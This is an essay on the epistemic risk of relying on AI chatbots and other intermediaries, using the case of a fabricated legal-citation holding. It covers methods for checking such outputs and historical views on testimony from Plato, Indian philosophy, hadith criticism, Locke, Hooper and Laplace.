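# Trusting Automated Outputs or Checking Them Directly: Does Machine-Mediated Knowledge Carry a Systematic Risk?

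## What counts as mediated knowledge and what counts as checking

Mediated knowledge is knowledge a person gets through an intermediary, such as a witness, a book, a thermometer or a computer program, rather than by observing the fact directly. Nearly everything people know about history, medicine or the law is mediated. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether the intermediary adds a risk of its own. The question has become practical now that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions that people used to take to a library or an expert.

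Suppose a lawyer in Pennsylvania is defending a client against a defamation claim and asks a chatbot for a precedent. The answer cites *Blackwell v. Eskin*, 916 A.2d 1123, 1128–29, a 2007 decision of the Pennsylvania Superior Court, as holding that a plaintiff must show the precise content of the defamatory statements and where they came from. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) takes this claim about *Blackwell* from a brief that an attorney filed in a federal court in May 2025. *Blackwell* is a real decision, but according to the paper, it contains nothing about identifying a speaker's defamatory words.

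The chatbot is a mediator, which means anything that carries information about a fact to a person who has not observed it. Its answer is an automated output, which is an answer, reading, summary or proof that a machine produces without a person working it out each time. The lawyer now runs an epistemic risk, which is the chance of holding a false belief or missing a true one because of how she forms her beliefs. She would miss a true belief if, for example, she threw out a genuine precedent because she could not confirm it.

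A citation contains several claims at once. In "916 A.2d 1123, 1128–29", 916 is the volume, "A.2d" is the series of law reports, 1123 is the page where the decision begins, and 1128–29 are the pages that should support the point. Liu and colleagues sort the errors they found in court filings into five kinds: the decision does not exist, the name and the number belong to different cases, the page is wrong, the quoted words do not appear, or the decision does not support the point. A check can test for one of these errors without testing for the others.

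### Five ways to check the answer

The least effort goes into asking the same chatbot again. If the new answer contradicts the old one, at least one of them is wrong, and the lawyer has learned something. If they agree, she has learned that the output is stable. Liu and colleagues had occasion to measure the gap between stable and true. They took 300 statements of what a court had held, which language models had generated for an earlier dataset. The makers of that dataset had marked a statement as sound when two answers from the model agreed, and 115 of the 300 passed. Liu and colleagues then looked up every case in Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and found only 42 correct statements. So at least 73 of the consistent ones were wrong. (The models are old and the sample favoured consistent answers on purpose, so these are not error rates for a current chatbot.)

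Opening a new conversation, so that the model cannot see its first answer, may not make its check independent. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, models judged wrong answers from six systems in fresh sessions, with the source of each answer hidden. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were still higher when the answer was its own. When the lawyer checks an answer this way, she still trusts everything the model learned in training, because she has not compared the answer with anything outside the model.

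Asking a different chatbot provides a somewhat independent check, but less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With only three wrong options, some of that agreement must be chance. But a majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such overlap is greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

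Getting a second model's opinion is still worthwhile. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models a passage from a US court opinion with the holding of a cited case blanked out, and had them choose among five candidates or "none of these". The true holding was missing from the list in just under a third of the items. The best of the text-generating models picked a wrong holding on 18.4% of items. When Demir accepted its answer only if a model of a different type agreed, the rate fell to 9.4%. But this created extra work, because the share of items sent to a person for review even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. In one item, all six text-generating models chose the same wrong holding, so a lawyer who polled them would not have discovered the mistake.

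If the answer came with a web address, the lawyer can follow it to test whether the page exists. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that between 5% and 18% of the addresses cited by each of ten systems did not open. Between 3% and 13% had probably never existed, since the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, held no copy. When they gave three models a tool for testing their own links, the share of dead links fell below 1%. This helps users, but it weakens the lawyer's test, because she learns less from finding that a link opens when nearly all of them do.

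She also trusts that the page, which the chatbot chose, supports the claim and is the right kind of source. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out that a blog post, a dissent and a controlling statute justify different kinds of claims.

Looking for *Blackwell* in a database of court decisions is a much better check, because whatever led the chatbot to output a false citation did not also put a matching entry in the database. Finding the decision is close to conclusive evidence that it exists and that the name, court and year fit together. Failing to find it is much weaker evidence that it was invented. The test set of Liu and colleagues contained 132 genuine citations that returned nothing in CourtListener, a free nonprofit database, and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged 65.9% of them as invented. CourtListener also has no information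 on whether a decision is still good law, and PACER, the official system for the federal courts, charges by the page. It also matters that the lawyer does the search herself, because a chatbot connected to the database may corrupt the records while processing them, as *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns.

The larger gap is that a search can confirm that a decision exists without checking what it held. Manrique and colleagues had an automated judge sort 5,140 citations of legal norms from the models' answers. It classed 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as real norms that did not support the claim, and 1.6% as non-existent. On those figures, checking only whether a norm exists would catch about one bad citation in thirty. The models worked without internet access, and the judge was itself a language model, although human reviewers agreed in 91% of cases with its verdict on whether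 an answer contained a bad citation. An existence check would also miss many bad citations in American courts, though a smaller share. Of 2,203 court matters in a public tracker, Demir counts 933 in which someone cited a real authority for something it does not support.

The last test, reading the decision, is the only one in which the lawyer herself compares the claim with the court's words. It is harder than it sounds, because false claims about real cases tend to be consistent with the decisions, and a reader who only skims for contradictions will usually miss such claims. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, shows a filing that cites *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly and then quotes a sentence about a lawyer's duty to supervise that fits the *Zubulake* decisions but does not appear in the opinion. To test language models, Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*,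 create similar claims, for instance by adding a filing date or length of criminal sentence that is plausible but that the decision never mentions.

Verma also tested fourteen model configurations as readers. They flagged 93–100% of the errors when he replaced the cited case with an unrelated one. When he changed only the page number within the same case, they flagged 37–61% of the errors in court opinions, and tended to accept a wrong page because its topic was right. Human readers also disagree with each other. Three legal analysts each labelled the same ten citations from each of two collections, and all three agreed on nine from one and eight from the other. These samples are tiny, but they are enough to show that readers have to use judgment. The lawyer also trusts that her copy is accurate and that no later court has overruled *Blackwell*, and she has to decide whether its jurisdiction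 and procedural posture suit her case.

### Direct checks and independent checks

Direct verification means testing a claim against the evidence itself, by observing, recalculating or reading the source, instead of relying on a report of it. A lawyer who reads *Blackwell* to learn what the court held is verifying directly, because the opinion is the evidence for the holding. For what the parties said to each other, the same opinion is only another report, written by judges who were not there. Directness is therefore a matter of degree that depends on the claim, and checks with no mediator at all are rare in law.

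A check is independent if its errors have different causes from those of the output it tests. Independence is separate from directness. A database search does not directly show the lawyer what the court held, but it is largely independent of the chatbot. If she reads only the passages the chatbot picked out, she sees the court's own words, but the check is not independent because the mistake may lie in what the chatbot left out.

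Independence also has degrees. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) divides it into four conditions for one machine reviewing another's work: the reviewer has not seen the conversation that produced the work, has not reviewed the work before, is not subordinate to the producer, and is a different model. Even a different model may make correlated errors, Song adds. In an experiment with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and text, one review by the model that wrote the work plus one by an outside model found 56.7% of the errors, against 42.7% for two reviews by the writing model. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The paper is a small preprint by a single author, and I would put no weight on the exact percentages.

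How much an outsider can check also depends on the form of the answer. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) discusses people who delegate programming to AI systems, and grades reasons as legible (a third party can read them), contestable (they specify what would overturn them) or verifiable (someone can check them against what the system does). A similar grading fits the lawyer's case. Her client, her opponent and the judge can only believe her or not if she passes on the bare statement that *Blackwell* supports her, but they can check the volume themselves if she adds the page and the sentence.

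### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Trust is a person's expectation that a source will be right. Reliance is adopting a source's answer or acting on it, whether or not the person trusts the source. People often have one without the other. A lawyer with an hour to the deadline may think the chatbot unreliable and file its citation anyway. Another may be nearly sure the citation is good and still read the decision to check. Researchers can learn about trust by asking people, but they have to observe what people do to learn about reliance.

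A systematic error leans in one direction or recurs under the same conditions, so it does not average out. Suppose the readings of a bathroom scale scatter randomly around the true weight, typically missing by a kilo in either direction. Averaging reduces this random error: if the readings are independent, the average of *n* of them has a typical error of 1/√*n* kilos, which is 0.2 kilos for 25 weighings. If a second scale always reads two kilos low, 25 weighings will agree closely, but their average will still be two kilos low.

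Asking a chatbot the same question again exposes mistakes that vary between attempts, but lends false support to those that recur. Asking a second chatbot helps unless it shares the first one's faults because it was built the same way. Recurring mistakes can be found by checking against something already known to be correct, as when someone tests a scale with an object of known weight. Once found, systematic error need not be worse than random error, since the owner of a scale that reads two kilos low can add two kilos to each reading. A chatbot's recurring mistakes can't be corrected this way because they have no fixed size or direction.

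### Three claims of different strength

People who say that mediated knowledge is risky may mean any of three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The mildest claim is that mediation can introduce error. A single verified case, such as the claim about *Blackwell*, proves it. The argument that every intermediary adds risk starts from this point, but it needs further premises to establish anything stronger, since every witness and every book can also introduce error.

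The claim that mediation leaves people worse informed on balance is much bolder. No list of chatbot errors can establish it, however long, because the claim is a comparison. Without the chatbot, the lawyer would research Pennsylvania law with a search engine, under a deadline, and would make some mistakes of her own. The checking program that Liu and colleagues built found more than ten typing errors in citations from appellate briefs lawyers filed before 2022. The evidence would have to show what the same people would have believed without mediation, and count missed truths as well as false beliefs. It is not obvious how to weigh the two. The most cautious model in Demir's test picked a wrong holding in 30.1% of the items with no correct option, the lowest rate among the hosted models compared, but it also declined to choose in 26.2% of the items that had one.

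Another claim is that the errors are of a kind that ordinary checking misses. Testing this requires evidence that matches particular errors with the checks people actually make and shows which errors get through, so overall error rates aren't enough. Verma's results make the kind of distinction needed, since they separate a wrong case from a wrong page, but the checkers were models, not lawyers. The claim is also separate from whether chatbots leave people better informed overall. It could be true even if they do, as long as nobody could spot the few remaining errors, and it could be false even if they don't, if ordinary checking would have caught the errors but people didn't check.

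## Older traditions on writing, hearsay and chains of report

People distrusted second-hand knowledge long before they could get it from machines. Athenian and Indian philosophers, early Muslim scholars and seventeenth-century English writers all found fault with some intermediary, but the faults differed, and most of these thinkers tried to control the intermediary rather than do without it. Passages from each group can still be quoted to support the claim that every mediator adds risk.

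### Plato on books and juries

In Plato's *Phaedrus* (about 370 BC), Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth invents writing and presents it to King Thamus as a potion for memory and wisdom (274c–275b). Thamus objects that people who rely on external marks will stop using their memories, and that they will hear many things without being taught, so they will seem to know much while mostly knowing nothing.

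Socrates then adds his own complaint, that writing cannot answer questions. He compares it to a painted figure, which looks alive but stays silent when someone questions it. Whatever the reader asks, written words go on signifying "just that very same thing forever". A text also passes as easily to people who cannot understand it as to people who can, and only its author can defend it against unfair attacks.

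Even a perfectly accurate manual would have all these faults. A reader who misunderstands it has nobody to correct him, and nothing on the page shows him his mistake, so he ends up more confident than he should be.

The remedy is dialectic (276a–277a), a conversation in which someone who knows the subject questions and answers a suitable pupil until the pupil can defend the ideas himself. Books serve only to remind people of what they already know. Plato thus replaces the book with another mediator, the teacher. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions, so the literal complaint that writing cannot do so doesn't apply to it. But Socrates wanted answers from someone who knows the subject, and a ready answer is poor evidence of knowledge.

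In Plato's dialogue, Phaedrus scoffs that Socrates makes up Egyptian stories whenever he likes. Socrates replies that people once listened contentedly to an oak or a rock, as long as it spoke the truth, whereas Phaedrus wants to know who is speaking and where he comes from. Here Socrates treats a claim's source as much less important than its truth.

Plato treats hearsay more harshly in the *Theaetetus*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* dates to about 369 BC. Theaetetus has proposed that knowledge is true opinion. Socrates answers with the case of jurors who must decide about a robbery they did not see (201a–c). A water-clock limits the speeches, so the speakers have time to persuade the jurors but not to teach them what happened. If the speakers persuade them of the truth, Socrates argues, the jurors reach a correct verdict without knowledge,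 because only someone who saw the robbery could know what happened.

Nawar (2013), in *Knowledge and True Belief at Theaetetus 201a–c*, discusses a puzzle that the classicist Myles Burnyeat found in the passage. The jurors might lack knowledge because the trial is too short, in which case a longer one could give it to them, or because they did not witness the events, in which case no trial could. Nawar replies that Socrates is speaking only of things one can know *only* by seeing them. Saying that only a doctor can cure certain illnesses implies that other illnesses need no doctor, and in the same way the passage leaves room for facts that people can learn from a teacher. On Nawar's reading, both seeing and learning can give knowledge because the knower's own abilities produce the belief, while a persuaded juror's belief is produced by the speaker's abilities.

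Plato stipulates that the jurors are right, so the example cannot show that hearsay leaves people with false beliefs. Socrates comes closer to showing this when he says in the same passage that orators can give people whatever opinion they like. Jurors who would have believed the other side if it had hired the better speaker are right by luck. Plato proposes no reform of the courts here, and the dialogue moves on to whether true opinion with an account is knowledge.

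### The Indian dispute over testimony

Classical Indian philosophers asked whether being told something is a source of knowledge in its own right. They called such a source a *pramāṇa*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy* explains that the term is stricter than its English counterpart, because a pramāṇa never produces a false belief. Someone who seems to see a snake where there is none has had only an imitation of perception. Likewise, a false report is only apparent testimony. The definition does not make hearers any safer, since they still have to tell testimony from its imitation.

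The Cārvāka school of materialists took the most restrictive position, accepting only perception as a source of knowledge. They rejected inference because it relies on generalisations of the form "every F is G", and nobody has perceived every F. They rejected testimony because the hearer has to presuppose that the speaker would tell the truth. This account comes from Mādhava's survey of the schools. Mādhava was not a Cārvāka, and the Indian Philosophy Blog's *sabda and the sciences* (2014) calls it controversial whether the school accepted only perception. If it did, it is the one clear case here of a tradition that rejects all intermediaries.

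The usual reply was that nobody could act as people do without relying on inference and the rest. Gaṅgeśa, a philosopher of the Nyāya school, added that the sceptic relies on generalisations whenever he speaks, because he uses words with repeatable meanings. This is a strong reply to a total ban, but it doesn't help anyone decide which reports to believe.

Dignāga, an early Buddhist logician, accepted both perception and inference, and treated testimony as a kind of inference. In the version of this argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Yogācāra Buddhists and the Vaiśeṣika school, the hearer reasons that the speaker is trustworthy and has said *p*, that trustworthy people who know the truth pass it on faithfully, and therefore that *p* is true. On this account, words by themselves guarantee nothing, so the hearer needs grounds for trusting the speaker. Buddhists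 had a stake in the matter because they rejected the authority of the Veda, their rivals' scripture. Hayes (1998) notes in *Buddhist philosophy, Indian* that focusing on questions of knowledge also let them set aside bitter disputes over which of their own scriptures were authentic.

Nyāya philosophers insisted that testimony is a separate source of knowledge. The *Nyāya-sūtra*, the school's founding text, defines it at 1.1.7 as the true statement of an *āpta*, a trustworthy authority. Vātsyāyana, who wrote the oldest surviving commentary in the fourth century, explains that an āpta knows the truth and wants to communicate it without deception. A person of any caste or nationality can qualify. The speaker may also have learned the fact from someone else, so chains of testimony are acceptable.

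According to Nyāya, Dignāga's side confuses knowing something with certifying that one knows it. A competent hearer normally understands and accepts a statement in a single step, and looks for reasons only when something raises a doubt. Nāgārjuna, a Buddhist sceptic, had objected that if every source of knowledge needs another to certify it, the certifying never ends. Vātsyāyana answered that people do sometimes certify their claims, but don't have to certify the sources they use to do so, and that everyday life would stop if they had to. A lawyer who looks up a case in a database without first auditing the database could give the same answer. That answer depends on her noticing when there is reason for doubt, and a fluent false statement may not give her any reason to doubt it.

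The schools also disagreed about whether a speaker's intentions matter. One branch of the Mīmāṃsā school held that a hearer can gain knowledge from a parrot, or from a liar who is mistaken about the facts and so tells the truth by accident. Nyāya philosophers replied that we would stop believing the statement if we learned that a parrot or a liar had produced it. Mīmāṃsā had a religious reason for its view, because it held that nobody composed the Veda and that the Veda is therefore free of the mistakes speakers make. Plato, in contrast, thought a text was worse off without its author.

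### The Kālāma Sutta as a charter of free inquiry

The Kālāma Sutta is the Buddhist text people most often quote in favour of finding things out for oneself. It is number 65 in the Book of the Threes of the *Aṅguttara Nikāya*, a collection of the Buddha's discourses. Visiting teachers come to the town of Kesaputta, each praising his own doctrine and running down everyone else's, and the Kālāmas who live there cannot tell which of them are speaking the truth.

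The Buddha agrees that they have reason to doubt. He tells them not to go by oral tradition, lineage, hearsay or scripture, or to accept a teaching because the speaker seems competent or because they think of him as their guru. He says they should abandon things when they know for themselves that those things are unwholesome, blameworthy, censured by the wise and harmful in practice, and live by what they know to be the opposite.

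Soma (1959) subtitled his translation, *Kālāma Sutta*, "The Buddha's Charter of Free Inquiry", and many readers have taken the discourse that way. That reading fits poorly with the Buddha's list of things not to go by, which also includes logical reasoning, inference and views accepted after pondering. Tan, in *Kesaputtiya Sutta*, rejects the label and calls the discourse perhaps the most misquoted of Buddhist texts.

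*Doubting the Kālāma-Sutta* (Evans, 2007) makes the most detailed case against the popular reading. The Kālāmas ask who is telling the truth, not what is true or how to discover it. The Buddha then has them evaluate greed, hatred and delusion, which are attitudes rather than doctrines. One criterion is what the wise praise or censure, which is circular for people who don't know whom to trust. The Kālāmas also cannot simply observe which attitudes lead to harm, because the Buddha teaches that many of the results come in later lives. At the end, they take refuge in the Buddha as lay followers instead of starting independent research.

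Bodhi (1988), in *A Look at the Kalama Sutta*, argues that the Buddha fitted his advice to the Kālāmas, who were not yet disciples. He gave them something they could verify at once, namely that greed and hatred cause harm and that giving them up brings peace. Someone who confirms this gains confidence in the teacher, and may then accept on trust what he cannot verify, such as rebirth. Evans thinks Bodhi makes excuses for the discourse when he should have questioned the usual interpretation. On both readings, the Kālāmas end up with a teacher.

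Bodhi's version describes a method people still use with any source, which is to check what they can and extend trust to the rest. This works only if the source is about as reliable on the claims they can't check as on the ones they can. A lawyer who tests a chatbot on famous cases she knows well learns little about how reliable it is on obscure ones.

The text is also less settled than its admirers suggest. A translator's note in an edition of the *Aṅguttara Nikāya* gives a parallel version in which the Buddha tells the Kālāmas *not* to doubt, because they lack the pure wisdom to know whether there is an afterlife or which deeds are transgressions. The familiar version still bears on testing claims. Thanissaro, in *Kalama Sutta*, denies that it lets people follow their own sense of right and wrong, because it sets a more rigorous standard. On his reading, people should not follow a report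 simply because its source seems reliable, or a preference simply because it seems logical, and must test any view.

### How hadith critics examined a chain

Muslim scholars built the most elaborate controls of any tradition discussed here. A hadith is a report of what the Prophet Muhammad said or did, and its *isnād* is the chain of people who passed it on. False attributions multiplied in the late seventh century, according to Yaqeen Institute's *Authenticating Hadith and the History of Hadith Criticism*, which presents the Sunni method from the perspective of Muslim scholarship. Ibn Sīrīn, who died in 729, recalled that people did not ask for an isnād until civil strife began. The jurist al-Shāfiʿī compared a person who gathers knowledge without asking its source to someone who gathers wood at night and may be carrying a viper in the bundle.

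Hadith critics demanded a chain of transmission, rated the people in it and looked for corroboration. *Sahih Muslim Introduction 32*, by the ninth-century collector Muslim ibn al-Ḥajjāj, gives an example of checking a chain link by link. A man asks the scholar Ibn al-Mubārak about a hadith that recommends praying and fasting on behalf of one's parents. Ibn al-Mubārak asks who transmitted it, and the man names Shihāb ibn Khirāsh, who heard it from al-Ḥajjāj ibn Dīnār. Ibn al-Mubārak considers both men trustworthy, but Ibn Dīnār had named no source and had attributed the words directly to the Messenger of Allah. Ibn al-Mubārak replies that between those two lies a wilderness that would kill the animals of anyone who tried to ride across it. The chain failed because of this gap, even though both transmitters were sound. He adds that nobody disputes giving charity on a parent's behalf, so he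 could reject the evidence without rejecting every related belief.

Hadith critics rated a transmitter on whether he was upright and whether he was accurate, and accuracy mattered far more. They went on accepting hadiths from Ismāʿīl ibn ʿUlayyah even though he once became so drunk that he had to go home on a donkey. They excluded al-Shādhakūnī, who had perhaps the best memory of his time, because he was known to alter hadiths to suit the occasion. To test accuracy, a critic collected everything a transmitter had reported from a given teacher and checked whether the teacher's other students reported it too. If they did for a very high share of his reports, he counted as reliable. The critic did not need to have met him, so later scholars could reassess transmitters who had died centuries earlier.

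Several separate chains of report are stronger evidence than one because they are unlikely to contain the same mistake. A single student may have misheard his teacher. If four others who listened for themselves report the same words, the words can be wrong only if all five misheard them in the same way, colluded, or copied one another. Corroboration therefore depends on how independent the witnesses are, and hadith scholars accounted for this by classifying a report by the smallest number of narrators at any stage. If ten people heard a report from two, who heard it from ten, it counts as having two narrators, since the later ten cannot correct a mistake the two made. The scholars also let a weak transmitter's reports support someone else's but not stand alone, and gave a known liar's reports no weight.

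The method has weak points. A forger could invent a chain or attach false words to a genuine one, much as the lawyer's brief cited *Blackwell* for a holding that the decision does not contain. Critics also disagreed about individuals. Mālik considered Ibn Isḥāq, the Prophet's biographer, highly unreliable, while Shuʿbah thought him impeccable. Later scholars discounted Mālik's opinion because he had a feud with Ibn Isḥāq. By about 900, Sunni scholars also held that all the Prophet's Companions were upright, which put the first link in each chain largely beyond criticism. The historian Joseph Schacht went much further in *The Origins of Muhammadan Jurisprudence* (1950), arguing that later scholars had extended many isnāds back to earlier and more authoritative figures. If he is right, some chains that look complete are the least trustworthy.

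### Locke and the Royal Society

John Locke argues in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), Book IV, chapters 15 and 16, that testimony gets weaker each time it is passed on. A credible man who vouches for something he knows is good proof of it, a second man who reports what the first one said is weaker proof, and a third who reports the second is weaker still. Locke cites a rule of English law that an attested copy of a record is good proof but a copy of a copy is not, however credible the witnesses. (How much each retelling weakens the proof depends on how reliable the links in the chain are, and on whether anyone along the way corrects mistakes.) Locke complains that people often treat an opinion as stronger because it is old and many writers have repeated it.

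Locke's remedy is to fit the strength of a belief to the evidence for it. He tells the reader to weigh the number of witnesses, their integrity and skill, the author's purpose when the testimony comes from a book, the consistency of the story, and any contrary testimony. The hearer's own experience also counts, though Locke saw that it could mislead. In his example, a Dutch ambassador told the King of Siam that water in Holland sometimes froze hard enough to bear an elephant. The king had believed the ambassador's other strange stories, but he was sure this one was a lie. His own experience supported that conclusion, so he rejected a truth he could have learned only from testimony.

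The Royal Society, founded in London in 1660, has the motto *Nullius in verba*, which it translates as "take nobody's word for it". The phrase comes from the first of Horace's *Epistles*, where the Roman poet writes that he is not bound to swear to the words of any master, meaning the head of a philosophical school. On that reading, the motto means refusing obedience to authorities such as Aristotle, and a person who follows it can still believe a witness.

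The members could not have followed the stricter version anyway. In *A Social History of Truth* (1994), the historian Steven Shapin shows how heavily Robert Boyle and his circle depended on other people's word. Assistants ran many of Boyle's experiments, and travellers supplied facts about places he never visited. Shapin argues that these men relied on the code of gentlemen. A gentleman of independent means supposedly had no motive to lie, and openly doubting his word was an insult. Almost nobody had an air pump, so Boyle performed trials before witnesses and published accounts so detailed, failures included, that readers could feel they had been present. Shapin and Simon Schaffer describe this practice in an earlier book, *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985).

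Other historians have questioned how much rank mattered. Barbara Shapiro, in *A Culture of Fact* (2000), traces the Society's standards to the way English courts assessed witnesses, which treated status as one consideration among several. Both sides accept that the Society's members relied on testimony, but they disagree about whom the members trusted and why. Shapin also argues, independently of his claims about gentlemen, that a person who distrusts one report has to trust others in order to check it. For example, someone who repeats an experiment still takes another person's word for what is in the bottles they use.

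### Whether the traditions agree on direct contact

Of these sources, only the Cārvāka position, if the school really held it, excludes every intermediary. The jury passage denies the jurors knowledge of one class of facts, and the other texts that people quote against intermediaries ask for a better teacher or for freedom from a master. The sources therefore don't provide the independent agreement that would be good evidence for direct contact with the facts.

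"Direct contact" also means different things in different texts. For the juror it would mean having seen the robbery, and for Phaedrus it means talking with someone who understands. Seeing and understanding can occur separately, since an eyewitness may understand nothing of what he saw, and a pupil can master a proof in geometry without having witnessed any event.

Those who accept intermediaries disagree most sharply over what to examine. Socrates tells Phaedrus to consider whether a claim is right and to forget who made it, whereas the hadith critics begin with who made it. Socrates' advice suits claims that the hearer can work through for himself, such as a proof, but it is useless for deciding whether somebody said something two centuries ago, when the only evidence is the people who passed the saying on. A claim about the holding in *Blackwell* is also historical, but the lawyer can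 read the original. If she examines the chain instead, she has less to go on than Ibn al-Mubārak had, because a chatbot that answers from its training names no transmitters and may produce a citation along with the claim without having drawn the claim from that source.

Nobody in these traditions made the comparison that would show whether mediation leaves people worse informed on balance, though the case of the King of Siam is a small piece of evidence that it does not. The hadith critics came closest to claiming that ordinary checking misses certain errors, because a forger who attached false words to a sound chain would get past anyone who checked only the names. They responded by adding a different kind of check, comparing a report with what the same teacher's other students had reported.

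## The argument that every intermediary adds risk

The argument needs five premises to get from the fact that an intermediary can introduce error to the conclusion that people are worse off relying on one.

1. Any mediator can alter what it carries, leave something out or add something.
2. A person who has only the output cannot tell a faithful output from an altered one.
3. So each mediator adds a chance of error that the person will not detect.
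4. The person could have had direct contact with the fact, and direct contact would have been more accurate.
5. The errors do not cancel out over many cases.

The conclusion is that relying on mediators is systematically riskier than doing without them.

Premise 4 is the first to compare a person who uses a mediator with one who does not, and most of the argument's problems are in that premise. Whether errors cancel out depends on whether they share causes, and many of the wrong answers about Colombian law seem to have shared them.

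### Who argues this way about AI

*Rationality Under AI Mediation*, an essay submitted to the online forum LessWrong, presents the most sweeping version of the argument. It warns that "there's something between you and reality now" and proposes a "Law of Mediated Collapse", which holds that practices that depend on people perceiving and judging for themselves fail wherever an algorithm becomes the main interpreter. In one example, screening software rejects a job applicant before anyone reads the résumé, and the applicant cannot find out why. The essay has little authority, since LessWrong's automated filter rejected it under a rule against text written with language models. It acknowledges that a mediating system may be accurate overall and may sometimes improve outcomes. Its main complaint is that people can no longer dispute decisions, which one can accept without accepting premise 4.

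Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make a more careful case in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They use the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language takes the place of weighing evidence, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. A search engine returns documents for the reader to compare, whereas a chatbot returns one fluent answer. The danger, they write, goes beyond possible errors, because such systems succeed "precisely by making evaluation optional". They also argue that a language model produces true and false sentences by the same process, so nothing in the process marks the false ones. Premise 2 requires only that true and false answers look alike to the reader, whatever goes on inside the model.

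A reply to them, *Beyond Epistemia* (2026), agrees that the risk is serious, particularly where people read generated answers without access to the documents behind them or enough opportunity to examine them critically. Premise 2 does not apply to a reader who has the documents, because she has more than the output.

Other writers worry about society as a whole. Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, expects the judgments of AI systems to influence what becomes public knowledge. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI produces, mediates and receives information. A claim may therefore have passed through more intermediaries than it appears to, because a model may have learned from text that other models wrote. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that this loop could distort the information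 everyone draws on and leave people unable to settle competing claims or even check a fact.

### Successive and concurrent witnesses

Locke argued in 1690 that testimony weakens each time someone passes it on. In 1699 George Hooper, an English clergyman, put numbers to this idea in *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, published anonymously in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*. The article measures belief by what a person would pay for insurance. Suppose a messenger reports that a ship has come in and that the hearer is £1,200 richer. If the hearer would pay up to £200, a sixth of that sum, to insure against the report's being false, he has five-sixths of full certainty, which is as good as being sure of £1,000.

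Hooper multiplies the reliabilities of successive reporters, who pass a story from one to the next. If each reporter preserves five-sixths of the story's certainty, 25/36 remains after two reporters and 125/216 after three. In general, if each of *n* links is faithful with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are faithful is *r*ⁿ. For ten links at 0.9, that chance is about 0.35. Hooper noticed that compound interest follows the same arithmetic. At 6% a year, money due in twelve years is worth about half its face value today, and a story loses about half its certainty after twelve reporters who each preserve 100/106 of it. If each preserves 1000/1001, the story doesn't lose half its certainty until the 695th reporter.

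Concurrent reporters, who each vouch for the fact separately, increase certainty instead of reducing it. If each gives five-sixths of certainty, the first leaves a sixth missing and the second supplies five-sixths of that sixth, so two reporters give 35/36 and three give 215/216. In general, *n* reporters who each give a certainty of *r* together give 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

Hooper used the two rules together to compare speech with writing. He supposed that a spoken tradition passes to new tellers every twenty years and falls to half its certainty after 240 years. If ten separate lines of tellers still agreed by then, their combined certainty would be 1023/1024. He thought a written copy might last a century and preserve 100/101 of the certainty of its source, so a single line of copies would take about 7,000 years to fall to half. On these assumptions, writing is a far safer intermediary than a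 storyteller, although Plato's Thamus distrusted it. Hooper also noted that any one detail of a report is more likely to be right than the whole report. If a story has six equally important details and five-sixths of certainty as a whole, he put the chance that any particular detail is right at 35/36.

John Craig, a mathematician and clergyman, published a treatise on the same subject in the same year. According to *Craig, John* (Dale, 2004), he argued that evidence for a historical event weakens with time, distance and the number of people who pass it along, and strengthens with the number of witnesses and independent lines of report. He then derived formulae for when the probability of an event would disappear. Readers were mostly unkind, and an 1837 encyclopedia called the work "a very silly attempt" to apply numbers to historical evidence.

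### What Laplace corrected

Pierre-Simon Laplace, who discusses testimony in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, also dismissed Craig's analysis as faulty. His own treatment shows that a long chain does not drive the probability of a fact to zero. It drives it back to whatever the probability was before anyone testified. If someone has drawn one of *N* equally likely numbers, and each of *n* people in a chain reports correctly with probability *r* and otherwise picks a wrong number at random, the last report is right with probability

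1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*) × (*r* − (1 − *r*)/(*N* − 1))ⁿ.

Suppose the answer to a yes/no question passes through two relays, each of which is right 90% of the time. Both are right in 81% of cases. In another 1% both are wrong and the second mistake reverses the first, so the final answer is right 82% of the time. After ten relays it is right about 55% of the time, well above the 35% chance that every relay was right. If the answer is instead one of a thousand possible numbers, a second mistake almost never corrects the first, and the chance of a right answer after ten relays is about 35%. A page number in a citation is more like this second case, while whether a court allowed an appeal is more like the yes/no question.

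The historian of statistics Stephen Stigler has since read Craig more generously. On his reading, as Dale explains it, Craig's "probability" is the logarithm of the ratio between how likely the surviving testimony would be if the event had happened and how likely it would be if the event had not. When that logarithm reaches zero, the testimony is equally likely either way and gives the hearer no evidence. The hearer would then be back at the starting probability, as in Laplace's account.

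Laplace's method also changes the rule for witnesses who agree. On a yes/no question with even odds, two independent witnesses who are each right five times in six give their shared answer a probability of 25/26, less than Hooper's 35/36. Witnesses who are right half the time add no support, however many agree, although Hooper's rule would make an answer nearly certain if ten of them gave it.

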